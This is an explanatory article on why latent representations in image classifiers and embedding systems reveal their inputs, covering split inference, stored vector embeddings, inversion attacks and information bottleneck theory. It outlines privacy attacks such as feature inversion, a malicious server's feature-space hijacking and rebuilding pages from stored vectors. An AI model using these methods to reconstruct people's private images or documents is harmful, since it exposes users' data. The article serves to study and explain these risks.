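# Why the latent representations inside classifiers reveal their inputs

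## What is a latent representation, and who can see it?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "goldfish". It consists of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. Engineers often treat the network as two parts. The first part, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers called the latent representation, or latent. The second part computes the label from that list alone. Papers also call the latent "features", an "embedding" or, when it is sent between computers, "smashed data".

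Researchers have shown that an attacker can often rebuild much of the original picture from its latent, although nobody trained the encoder to preserve the picture. The people who build these systems have often assumed that latents are safe to share because a person sees only a column of meaningless decimals.

### One photograph through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Given a phone picture of a goldfish, the PyTorch version first shrinks it to 256 pixels on its shorter side, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre, and rescales the colour values by fixed constants. The encoder never receives anything outside that square, so no latent contains it. The encoder's input is a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel,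 150,528 numbers in all.

The first layer slides 64 small filters across the square and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later stages combine these responses into coarser grids with more values, called channels, at each position. The shapes below come from the ResNet paper and from *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, which describes one trained copy of the network on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models.

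| Point in the network | Shape | Values | Compared with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2.7 times |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 1.3 times |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 0.67 times |
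| Average pooling | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1/74 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/151 |

The latent holds more numbers than the photograph through the fourth stage and fewer after the last stage. At every stage, the grid keeps the photograph's layout, so the values in the grid's top left corner describe the top left of the photograph. Average pooling then removes that layout by replacing each of the 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 values with its mean. A final layer turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 class scores, and the highest score gives the label.

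An engineer can cut the network wherever it suits the application, so any of the rows between photograph and scores can serve as the latent. "The latent" of ResNet-50 usually means the 2,048 pooled values. An engineer who cuts the network after the second stage instead sends out a latent four hundred times larger.

### Where latents leave their owner's hands

When the whole network runs on one machine, the latent sits in memory for a few milliseconds and nobody else sees it. Split inference, split training and stored embeddings can expose it to other parties.

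In split inference, the encoder runs on the user's device and sends only the latent to a server, which runs the rest of the network. This suits devices with little computing power. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera that sends its features to a server for object detection. It notes that many people assume the image is protected because the server never receives it.

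Split training, or split learning, divides the work between client and server while the network is still learning. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, explain that the client runs the first layers on its own data and sends the latents to the server, which completes the calculation, measures the error and works backwards from it to update the model. If the client is a hospital, someone who obtains the latents could approximate the original scans. Unlike in split inference, the server can also influence the client's encoder, because it returns gradients, the correction signals from which the encoder learns. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, describe a "feature-space hijacking" attack in which a malicious server forges these signals to train the encoder to produce latents that the attacker already knows how to decode.

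Stored embeddings are latent representations saved on disk. A company encodes its documents or photographs once, stores the vectors in a database, and compares them to find similar items. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Xiao (2026) studied search systems that store about a thousand vectors for each page image, often in a database run by another firm. Xiao's attack rebuilt pages from those vectors alone, and the rebuilt pages contained 47% of the original words. A stored latent is also exposed for longer than one in transit, because a thief who copies it can wait for better attacks.

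Operators commonly encrypt the connection between device and server, which stops an eavesdropper on the line. But the server has to decrypt the latent to run the remaining layers, and it then holds exactly the numbers that left the device. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud, which performs its share of the inference correctly but also tries to reconstruct the input. The user gets the right label and has no sign of the attempt. Cryptographers have built protocols that let a server compute on data it cannot read, but Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, judge that the computing and communication these protocols require limit their real-time use.

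### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the encoder's architecture and weights, so they can calculate how any change to a candidate image would change its latent. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats white-box access as the worst case. Such access is also common in split inference, because the company that runs the server has often built the encoder and shipped it to the device.

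A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the latents that come out. In the setting that Perera and colleagues study, the attacker runs a collection of images through the encoder once and trains a second network to reconstruct each image from its latent. After that, the attacker needs no further access to the encoder, and doesn't need to know its design or which layer the latents come from.

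Both kinds of attacker usually rely on auxiliary images, which are their own pictures that resemble the victim's. They use these to build training pairs and to learn what a plausible input looks like. Researchers disagree about how strong an assumption this is. Qiu and colleagues point out that the internet has many public datasets, so an attacker on a face recognition system can use other faces. *Uncovering Risks of Data-Free Feature Vector Inversion Attacks Against Vector Databases* (2025) calls the assumption too strong for many real situations and studies attacks that do not need such data. The objection is weak for faces and street scenes but stronger for images that rarely appear in public, such as those from a specialised industrial sensor.

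Keeping the encoder secret helps less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues describe an early study of split inference by Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee, in which one attacker could not even query the encoder and first built an approximation of it. Xiao's attack identifies the encoder from the stored vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Morris and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's space into another's without the original encoder or any matched examples. The translated vectors revealed enough to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes, which is much less than recovering the text.

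### Two attacks that share a name

Feature inversion reconstructs a single input from its latent. Qiu and colleagues do this with faces. Given the latent of a user's photograph, their method searches an image generator's outputs for a picture whose latent matches. This gives the attacker an approximation of the photograph, even if the person in it never appeared in the classifier's training data.

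Training-data inversion starts from a trained model, without the latent of any particular input. In the first such attack on a face classifier, by Fredrikson and colleagues in 2015, the attacker picks a person the classifier can recognise and adjusts an image's pixels until the classifier gives that person a high confidence score. Zhou and colleagues explain that on deep networks this search tends to produce high-scoring images that depict nothing. GMI, a 2020 attack, therefore searched only among faces from a generator trained on public photographs. The result is usually a representative likeness of the person, and seldom a copy of a training picture.

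Training-data inversion threatens the people whose pictures were used to train the model, while feature inversion threatens everyone who uses the finished system. Zhou and colleagues, like much of the literature, call both attacks "model inversion", so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attack it refers to.

### Counting what a latent gives away

Information theory can measure how much information about an input X remains in its latent Z. The entropy of X is the uncertainty about X before anyone has seen Z. It is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible input. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

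Suppose a phone holds eight pictures and its owner sends one at random. Each picture shows a cat or a dog, sitting or running, indoors or outdoors, and each combination occurs once. Three yes-or-no questions identify the picture, so its entropy H(X) is 3 bits. The label, cat or dog, accounts for one of those bits.

If the encoder outputs the animal and the setting but not the pose, someone who sees the latent can narrow eight pictures to two. The remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, H(X|Z) = 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which the latent reduces the uncertainty, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. One of those bits is needed to predict the label, and the other reveals to the server whether the user was at home.

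The two remaining pictures are the preimages of the latent, meaning the inputs that the encoder maps to it, so nothing in the latent can distinguish them. The attacker may still guess well by using a prior, which is knowledge of which inputs are likely. If the animals in this household are sitting in nine pictures out of ten, the uncertainty about the pose falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and an attacker who always answers "sitting" is right 90% of the time, even though the encoder removed the pose.

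ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, so its label carries at most about 10 bits. The cropped input photograph takes up 1,204,224 bits at the usual 8 bits per colour value. Its entropy is much lower, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but still far above 10 bits. According to the information bottleneck principle, the latent should keep the few bits needed for the label and as little else as possible.

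### Measuring a reconstruction

Bits don't measure how close a rebuilt picture is to the original, so researchers compare the two images directly. The simplest measure, mean squared error (MSE), is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE in decibels, with higher numbers meaning a closer match. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so an MSE of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full range, gives 20 decibels, and a tenfold smaller MSE gives 30.

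Both measures compare images one value at a time, so a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels scores badly even though it looks the same to a person. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead feeds both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their features, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. A lower score means the images are more similar, and identical images score zero.

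PSNR and LPIPS can disagree sharply. Perera and colleagues tested several attacks on ConvNeXt, an image network, including the earlier FIA-Align and FIA-Flow. These two had almost the same PSNR, 21.79 and 21.86 decibels, but their LPIPS was 0.431 and 0.201. PSNR is based on squared error, which favors a blurred average of all the images that fit the latent, whereas a generative method produces sharp detail. Some of that detail is invented, since the latent does not determine it. A good LPIPS score therefore shows that a reconstruction looks right, but details such as a number plate may still be wrong.

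Testing what a reconstruction can be used for can be more informative about privacy than counting the words it recovers. Xiao did both, using the rebuilt pages as search queries against the stored index. The search ranked the original page first 98.4% of the time.

### Cases outside research

Three brief searches in December 2026 found no documented case of anyone outside research rebuilding private inputs from latents. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a server can invert the latents it normally receives without changing anything its users could notice. Khan and Michalas observe that passive attacks are harder to detect than active ones.

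Systems that store latents have been breached or left exposed. On 6 December 2026, Antipov's *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (2026) reported that intruders had gained administrator access to the cloud systems that serve customers' clusters at Qdrant, a vector database company. Xiao's attack starts from that kind of access, though a breach is not itself an inversion. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), describes hundreds of unsecured language-model servers and vector databases that the security firm Legit Security found open to the internet, exposing emails, financial records and access keys in readable form. Vector databases often store the source text beside each vector, and a thief who finds both does not need to invert the vectors.

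## Why is the latent called an information bottleneck, and what does the name promise?

A bottleneck is a narrow passage that limits how much gets through. Researchers use the word for latents in three ways: for a layer with few values, a layer that engineers add so that a device has less data to send, and a principle from information theory about what a representation should keep. Each use suggests that most of the information in the photograph stays on the device. Only the principle limits the amount of information itself, and ordinary classification training does not enforce that limit.

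### Layers with few values

ResNet-50's pooled latent has far fewer values than the photograph, but the number of values only loosely limits how much information it can hold. A computer normally stores each of the 2,048 values in 32 bits, so the pooled latent takes up 65,536 bits, over six thousand times what the label needs. A single value could identify any of the eight pictures on the phone if the encoder output 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on.

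In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) showed that a layer's width can be a misleading guide to how much of its input can be recovered. For each convolutional layer of nine pretrained networks, they tried to reconstruct the layer's input patch from its output, using only weighted sums. Four layers of ResNet-50 each turn 1,152 values into 128, a ninefold reduction, yet the method recovered 52%, 85%, 52% and 38% of the variance in their inputs.

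This happens because many of the 1,152 values in a layer's input rise and fall together, so a patch varies in fewer independent directions than it has values. About 450 directions covered 98% of the variance at the layer with 85% recovery, compared with about 970 at the layer with 38% recovery. The recovery figures are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more, and they are for a single layer's input, not the original photograph.

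### Layers added to save bandwidth

A device that runs ResNet-50 only up to an early cut sends more values than the photograph contains, so engineers insert a narrow layer at the cut. *SC2 Benchmark* (2022) defines this kind of bottleneck by its data size, which is smaller than the input's. The survey *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (2021) describes a designer who tries to minimise the size of the latent, the work on the device and the change in the network's output. In one object detector from the survey, the inserted layer reduced the transmitted data by 94% and lowered mean average precision, a standard detection score, by one point. The design in *BottleFit* (2022) sends up to 77.1% less data than a JPEG of the picture, with at most 0.6% loss of accuracy.

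None of these targets measures what the latent reveals, and a compressor can save a lot of data by removing repetition that was no use to an attacker. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler et al., 2026) examined sparse latents, in which the device sends only the non-zero values and their positions. The study tested the two parts separately, by sending the positions alone and by keeping the values but scrambling their positions. Most of the leakage came from the positions.

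Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's latents with JPEG at a quality setting of 3, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by no more than 2.0%, and then trained their attack on the compressed latents. It still recovered images, and its lead over the best rival attack grew from 0.71 to 9.28 on FID, a score for how realistic a set of images looks. They attribute the larger lead to the compressed latents carrying less information, so that an attack has to generate more of the picture. Compression therefore did deprive the attacker of some information, and the attack made up part of what it produced.

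A narrow latent helps against a different threat, which is tampering. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, studied an attacker who intercepts the latent on its way to the server and alters it slightly so that the server returns a wrong label. They argue that a smaller latent makes the system harder to mislead but somewhat less accurate, and that a latent from a deeper layer also makes it harder to mislead but requires more computing on the device. Their tests with ten attacks on six network architectures support both points. In a small network for handwritten digits, changes of the same maximum size per value cut accuracy to 79% when made to the image and to 89% when made to the latent. This resistance to tampering doesn't prevent someone from reconstructing the photograph, because they only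 have to read the latent.

### The principle of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it gives about another variable. For speech, that variable could be the words or the speaker's identity, and for photographs of faces, the names of the people. A transcript of a speech has far less entropy than the sound wave and keeps every word, but it is a poor summary for someone who wants to know who was speaking. A good summary squeezes the signal through a "bottleneck" of limited size while keeping the information about the chosen variable. Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed the same problem in 1975 for another purpose, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020).

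For a classifier, let X be the input, Y the label and Z the latent. The principle is to choose the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The second quantity, I(Z;Y), is the number of bits that the latent contains about the label. The constant β sets the tradeoff between the two quantities, so one more bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds more than 1/β bits about the label. When β is 0, the best encoder gives every input the same latent. As β grows without limit, the latent can become arbitrarily detailed. Some papers multiply I(X;Z) by β instead, so a large β in those papers means strong compression.

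The encoder computes Z from X without seeing Y. In any such chain, the data processing inequality holds: I(Z;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Y) nor I(X;Z). Processing can lose information but cannot create it. Applied to successive layers Z₁, Z₂ and so on, this gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ …

so a deeper layer never holds more bits about the photograph than an earlier one. The inequality also binds the attacker. However good the reconstruction method is, it cannot extract more about the photograph than the latent contains, and any further correct detail comes from the prior.

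The inequality also holds when no information is lost, and a step loses nothing if a later computation could undo it. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, points to invertible networks, whose layers all hold the same information about the input and which still classify very well. Alomrani also argues that residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, break the chain. ResNet-50 uses these connections throughout, but the chain still holds if Z includes everything the later layers receive, as the output of each ResNet-50 stage does.

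### Eight pictures and one label

The table compares five possible latents for the phone's eight equally likely pictures from earlier, with the animal as the label and β set to 2.

| What the latent keeps | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | I(X;Z) − 2 I(Z;Y) | Chance of guessing the exact picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, pose and setting | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Animal and setting | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
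| Animal | 1 | 1 | −1 | 25% |
| Setting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |

A server can always identify the animal from a latent that includes it, whether the latent holds three bits or one. The objective is lowest when the latent keeps only the animal.

Ordinary classification training minimises a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With the three-bit latent, the final layers can learn which four codes mean "cat" and give the right answer with probability 1, so the loss can reach zero, as it can with the one-bit latent. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, show that in general the cross-entropy loss equals H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the latent is known, plus a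 term for how badly the final layers use the latent. I(X;Z) does not appear in the loss, so training does not directly penalise a latent that keeps the pose and the setting.

### Training for the principle

An engineer who wants the compression has to add it to the loss, but nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces I(X;Z) with an upper bound that a network can minimise.

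For each image, their encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every latent value, then draws the value at random from the Gaussian distribution they describe. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's distribution and a reference Gaussian that is the same for all images. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. An image therefore adds a lot to the loss if its latents sit in a tight cluster of their own, and little if they could have come from any other image. Averaged over all images, the divergence is never smaller than I(X;Z), so reducing it lowers an upper limit on how much the latent can reveal about the image.

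On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this training gave an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without it. The best results came when the latent held roughly 10 to 100 bits about the image, as measured by this bound. The label needs only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the error rose sharply when I(X;Z) fell below that. When Alemi and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to 0, training shrank the random spread almost to nothing and the encoder became practically deterministic, so the compression had come from the penalty.

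Alemi and colleagues also tried a latent of only two numbers. At intermediate settings of β, the latents for different images of the same digit overlapped so much that an outsider would struggle to tell which image a latent came from. This overlap makes bottleneck training attractive as a defence against inversion.

Each value of β normally requires its own trained network. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, instead trained one representation with no compression penalty, froze it, and fitted a small compressor and decoder for each level of compression. On four image datasets, this gave an average accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for variational networks trained from scratch. Most of the gain came at strong compression, where the variational networks collapsed. But nothing limits what the frozen representation keeps, so in split inference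 the device would have to run the compressor before sending anything.

### The claim that ordinary training compresses anyway

Most classifiers are trained without such a penalty. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) claimed that networks compress their inputs anyway. If that were true of image classifiers, training alone would remove the pose and the setting, and latents would reveal less about their inputs than their size suggests.

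Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, with up to seven layers of 2 to 12 neurons each, on a made-up task with 4,096 possible inputs and a yes-or-no label. The neurons used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 equal intervals and counted which combinations occurred. The layers gained information about the label in a short early phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer one. They proposed that once the error is small, the corrections to the weights are mostly noise, and the weights drift at random in ways that blur irrelevant detail. They believed that this compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

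Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, in place of tanh. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount, the network classified about as well, but the compression phase vanished. ResNet-50 uses ReLU. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) still cite this work as a challenge to the theory. However, Gabrié and colleagues, whose work Spiridonov and colleagues summarise, found that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task.

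### Clustering that looked like compression

A deeper objection is that the quantity in the plots could not have changed at all. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) considered deterministic networks with neurons such as tanh, whose output always rises with their input. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite. If the set of inputs is finite, I(X;Z) equals H(X) for practically any setting of the weights, because two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same latent. This holds even in narrow layers, since the differences can sit in the later decimal places. For the 4,096 inputs above, the true value is 12 bits at every layer and throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues used smaller intervals, the plotted curves rose towards that constant.

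The eight pictures show how the error arises. Suppose the latent is one tanh value, and before training each picture gives a value in a different interval, so the estimate is 3 bits. After training, the four cats give −0.98, −0.97, −0.96 and −0.95, and the four dogs give 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. All the cats now fall in the lowest of the 30 intervals and all the dogs in the highest, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the value to two decimal places is still enough to identify the exact picture.

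Inputs of the same class had moved closer together, and the use of intervals made this clustering look like a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron so that they could measure a quantity that really can change. A digit classifier with low noise made 50 errors, the same number as without noise. I(X;Z) is finite in these noisy networks, and in some of them it fell during training as inputs of one class bunched together and the noise made them harder to tell apart.

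Clustering therefore protects an input's privacy only from someone who has an imprecise copy of the latent. In split inference, the server receives the numbers as the device sent them. If the device rounds them or adds noise first, clustering helps protect privacy, because differences between pictures of the same class are the first to disappear.

### When the picture settles the label

Kolchinsky and colleagues found problems with the principle itself in the usual case where each picture has exactly one correct label. One is that an engineer cannot get a moderately detailed latent by adjusting β. In the eight-picture example, the best latent keeps only the animal whenever β is above 1 and is empty whenever β is below 1.

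They also showed that some optimal latents are useless as summaries. An encoder that sends the label 60% of the time and a blank otherwise is optimal for its number of bits, although it just chooses at random whether to send the label. In a multi-layer network that makes few errors, every layer must hold nearly all the information about the label. Layers can then differ in how much else they keep, but they cannot trade accuracy for compression in the way the earlier theory proposed. These results all hold approximately when the labels are slightly noisy.

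The first problem arises in split inference. An encoder that meets the information bottleneck principle perfectly sends only the label, and a device that can compute the label doesn't need the server. Any latent that still needs substantial processing on the server therefore contains more than the label.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has lasted partly because the information is hard to measure. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), studies disagree on whether a compression phase occurs because the common estimators are so sensitive to their settings. Nash and colleagues have nonetheless estimated the information at each layer of image classifiers.

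Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the infinities by using hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible states, so it holds at most 10 bits of information, which the experimenter can measure by counting. But 10,000 test images give a reliable count only for layers of up to about ten neurons. Beyond that, nearly every image produces its own pattern, so the estimate stays near log₂ of the number of images, whatever the true value is.

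Within those limits they trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with just above 3.3 bits, so it had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. So compression does happen without a bottleneck penalty, at least in small layers like these.

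Keeping less information about the input did not reliably accompany better classification. In one type of network trained on MNIST, less information went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1), and in another it went with lower accuracy (+0.78). The link was strongest (+0.86) in networks with a narrow middle layer trained on pictures of clothing, where those that kept more information were more accurate. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a more accurate classifier reveals less about its inputs.

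*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects the late fall in information with neural collapse, in which inputs of one class tend to end up at nearly the same point in the last layers. Like Goldfeld and colleagues, it adds a small amount of noise so that the information is finite. The result fits the clustering account and places the effect near the end of the network, whereas split inference often cuts the network much earlier.

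### Which bottleneck protects the input?

A latent can have few values and save bandwidth without being private. The information bottleneck principle does imply some privacy if someone has established a small upper bound on I(X;Z), the mutual information between the picture and the latent. By the data processing inequality, a latent with few bits about the picture also has few bits about any attribute of it. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) proves that the mutual information between private and disclosed data limits how much an attacker can gain, for any bounded measure of the attacker's error.

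A latent must keep very little information about its input to avoid identifying it. The best variational networks of Alemi and colleagues kept 10 to 100 bits about a handwritten digit, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

A low average can also hide severe cases. Suppose there are about a million equally likely pictures, or 20 bits of entropy, and a faulty encoder sends the whole picture for one user in a hundred and a blank for everyone else. Then I(X;Z) is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 bits, which looks excellent even though one user in a hundred has their whole picture exposed. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) makes the general criticism that mutual information does not account for the probability that an attacker guesses correctly.

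Privacy also depends on which bits the latent keeps. Suppose that the phone's owner wants to hide whether they are at home. A latent that keeps only the setting gives this away with one bit, while a latent that keeps the animal and the pose holds two bits and reveals nothing about it. The privacy funnel minimises what the latent reveals about a named private attribute while keeping the latent informative about the rest. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls the ideal case, zero bits about the private attribute, "perfect privacy". The information bottleneck does not single out a private attribute and protects whatever is not the label. If the label itself is the secret, such as a diagnosis made from a scan, an encoder that follows the principle perfectly still sends it.

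## Why does a trained encoder keep more about the input than the label needs?

ResNet-50's pooled latent can hold 65,536 bits, and the label needs only about 10. This spare capacity doesn't prove that the latent keeps more than the label, since a latent that could only hold one of 1,000 fixed codes would take up the same space and reveal nothing else. But identifying an image takes little extra information. Twenty-one bits, about one three-thousandth of the latent's capacity, are enough to distinguish all 1.28 million images ResNet-50 was trained on.

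Most of the surplus is there before training starts, and training gives the network little reason to remove it.

### What the training rewards

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. ResNet-50's last layer computes the class scores as Wz + b, where z is the latent, W is a table of weights with a row of 2,048 for each class, and b is a constant for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the correction signal that reaches the latent is

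∂L/∂z = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ

where L is the loss, pₖ is the probability of class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and wₖ is the row of W for class k.

Suppose the photograph shows a goldfish. If the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.6, the goldfish row has a weight of −0.4 in the sum. At a probability of 0.99, its weight is −0.01, and the weights of the other 999 classes add up to 0.01. The signal therefore fades as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, regardless of what else the latent holds about the photograph.

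The signal also points only in directions that the last layer responds to. W has 1,000 rows, so it responds to at most 1,000 independent directions in the 2,048-dimensional latent. The latent can change along at least 1,048 other independent directions without changing any score. An encoder could use those directions to record the time on a clock in the background, and the loss would be the same.

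Engineers usually also add weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that tends to shrink signals no class uses. Most training runs also show the network cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each photograph, which trains it to give every copy the same label. Neither requires the copies to have the same latent. Shrinking a signal does not delete it, because a 32-bit value keeps about seven significant digits however small it is.

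### What it takes to tell a thousand classes apart

Identifying the right label takes more information than the label itself contains. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, and separating a basenji from a beagle depends on details such as the coat and the ears. The encoder computes the same 2,048 features for every photograph, so it needs features that help with all 1,000 classes. A feature that responds to orange helps to separate goldfish from other fish, but it also responds to a passer-by's orange coat. If goldfish often appear in bowls, a feature that responds to glass bowls also lowers the loss, and the latent then describes the background. Similarly, if the encoder uses an animal's outline to identify it, the latent also holds information about the animal's pose.

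Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, measured how many directions a classifier of their own design used. They took its pooled latents for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, kept only the directions with the largest variance, and trained simple classifiers on those. Accuracy fell significantly only when they kept fewer than about 200 directions, although a label among 100 classes can be encoded in less than 7 bits. The number of directions is somewhat inflated because they chose them by variance rather than usefulness. A linear classifier for 100 classes needs at most 99 directions.

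### Random filters already pass the picture on

A network starts with random weights. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built small networks with random filters and trained only the classifier that read their output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three random layers gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the filters were trained too. The random filters were chosen without regard to the classes, so nothing made them favour information about the label over anything else in the picture.

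The mathematical explanation comes from compressive sensing, the study of how to recover a long signal from a few measurements. Let Φ be a matrix with fewer rows than columns, which turns a long list z into a shorter list Φz. It has the restricted isometry property if, for every z with at most k non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the length of z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and δ is a distortion below 1. Large enough random matrices have this property with high probability. Now take two different signals with at most k/2 non-zero entries each. Their difference has at most k non-zero entries, so Φ roughly preserves its length, and the two signals cannot end up as the same short list. Over all possible lists, Φ sends many inputs to the same output. Over the sparse ones it never does.

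Gilbert and colleagues apply this to a convolutional layer by treating the picture x as a sum of a few filter patterns, x = Wᵀz, where W is now the matrix of the layer's filters and the sparse list z gives the amount of each pattern. The layer multiplies x by W and gets WWᵀz, which is close to z if Wᵀ nearly preserves lengths. Multiplying this output by Wᵀ then gives an approximation of the picture. ReLU sets the negative half of the list to zero, but trained filters tend to come in opposite pairs, so when one filter's output becomes zero, its partner outputs the missing value.

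They prove that the error in rebuilding one layer's input, as a fraction of the input's length, is at most

5δ₂ₖ / (1 − δₖ) × √((1 + δ₂ₖ) / (1 − δ₂ₖ))

where the two distortions are those for lists with k and with 2k non-zero entries. If both are 0.05, the error is at most 28%. If both are 0.2, the limit is above 150% and guarantees nothing. On artificial signals that fit the model, the measured errors were mostly between 10% and 20%.

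Trained networks fit the model less well. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the learned filters resemble one another much more than random filters do, contrary to the theory's assumptions, although one late layer tested still nearly preserved lengths. The proof also covers only one layer at a time. Photographs rebuilt from the fourth of VGG-16's five stages, using its learned filters and a pretrained decoder, had an error of 38%. The same decoder had an error of 44% when given random numbers, so it supplied much of the picture itself. The gap was larger at the first stage, where the error was 42% with the learned filters and 61% with random numbers.

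### Photographs vary in few directions

The theory needs inputs with a simple structure, which photographs have. Setting the 150,528 colour values of a picture at random would almost always produce static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real photographs lie on or near a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible pictures. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it.

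Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ, so in high dimensions most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. If Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one image is

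d = [ (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹

with j running from 1 to k − 1. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 give a dimension of 1.3. Distances of 0.90, 0.95 and 1 give 12.8. For ImageNet the result was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used.

These numbers are probably much too low. Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures from an image generator, where they could control how many of the generator's inputs varied. With 32 inputs varying and ten neighbours, the estimate was 27, but with 64 or 128 inputs varying it was only about 32. When they added random noise in 2,560 directions to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197.

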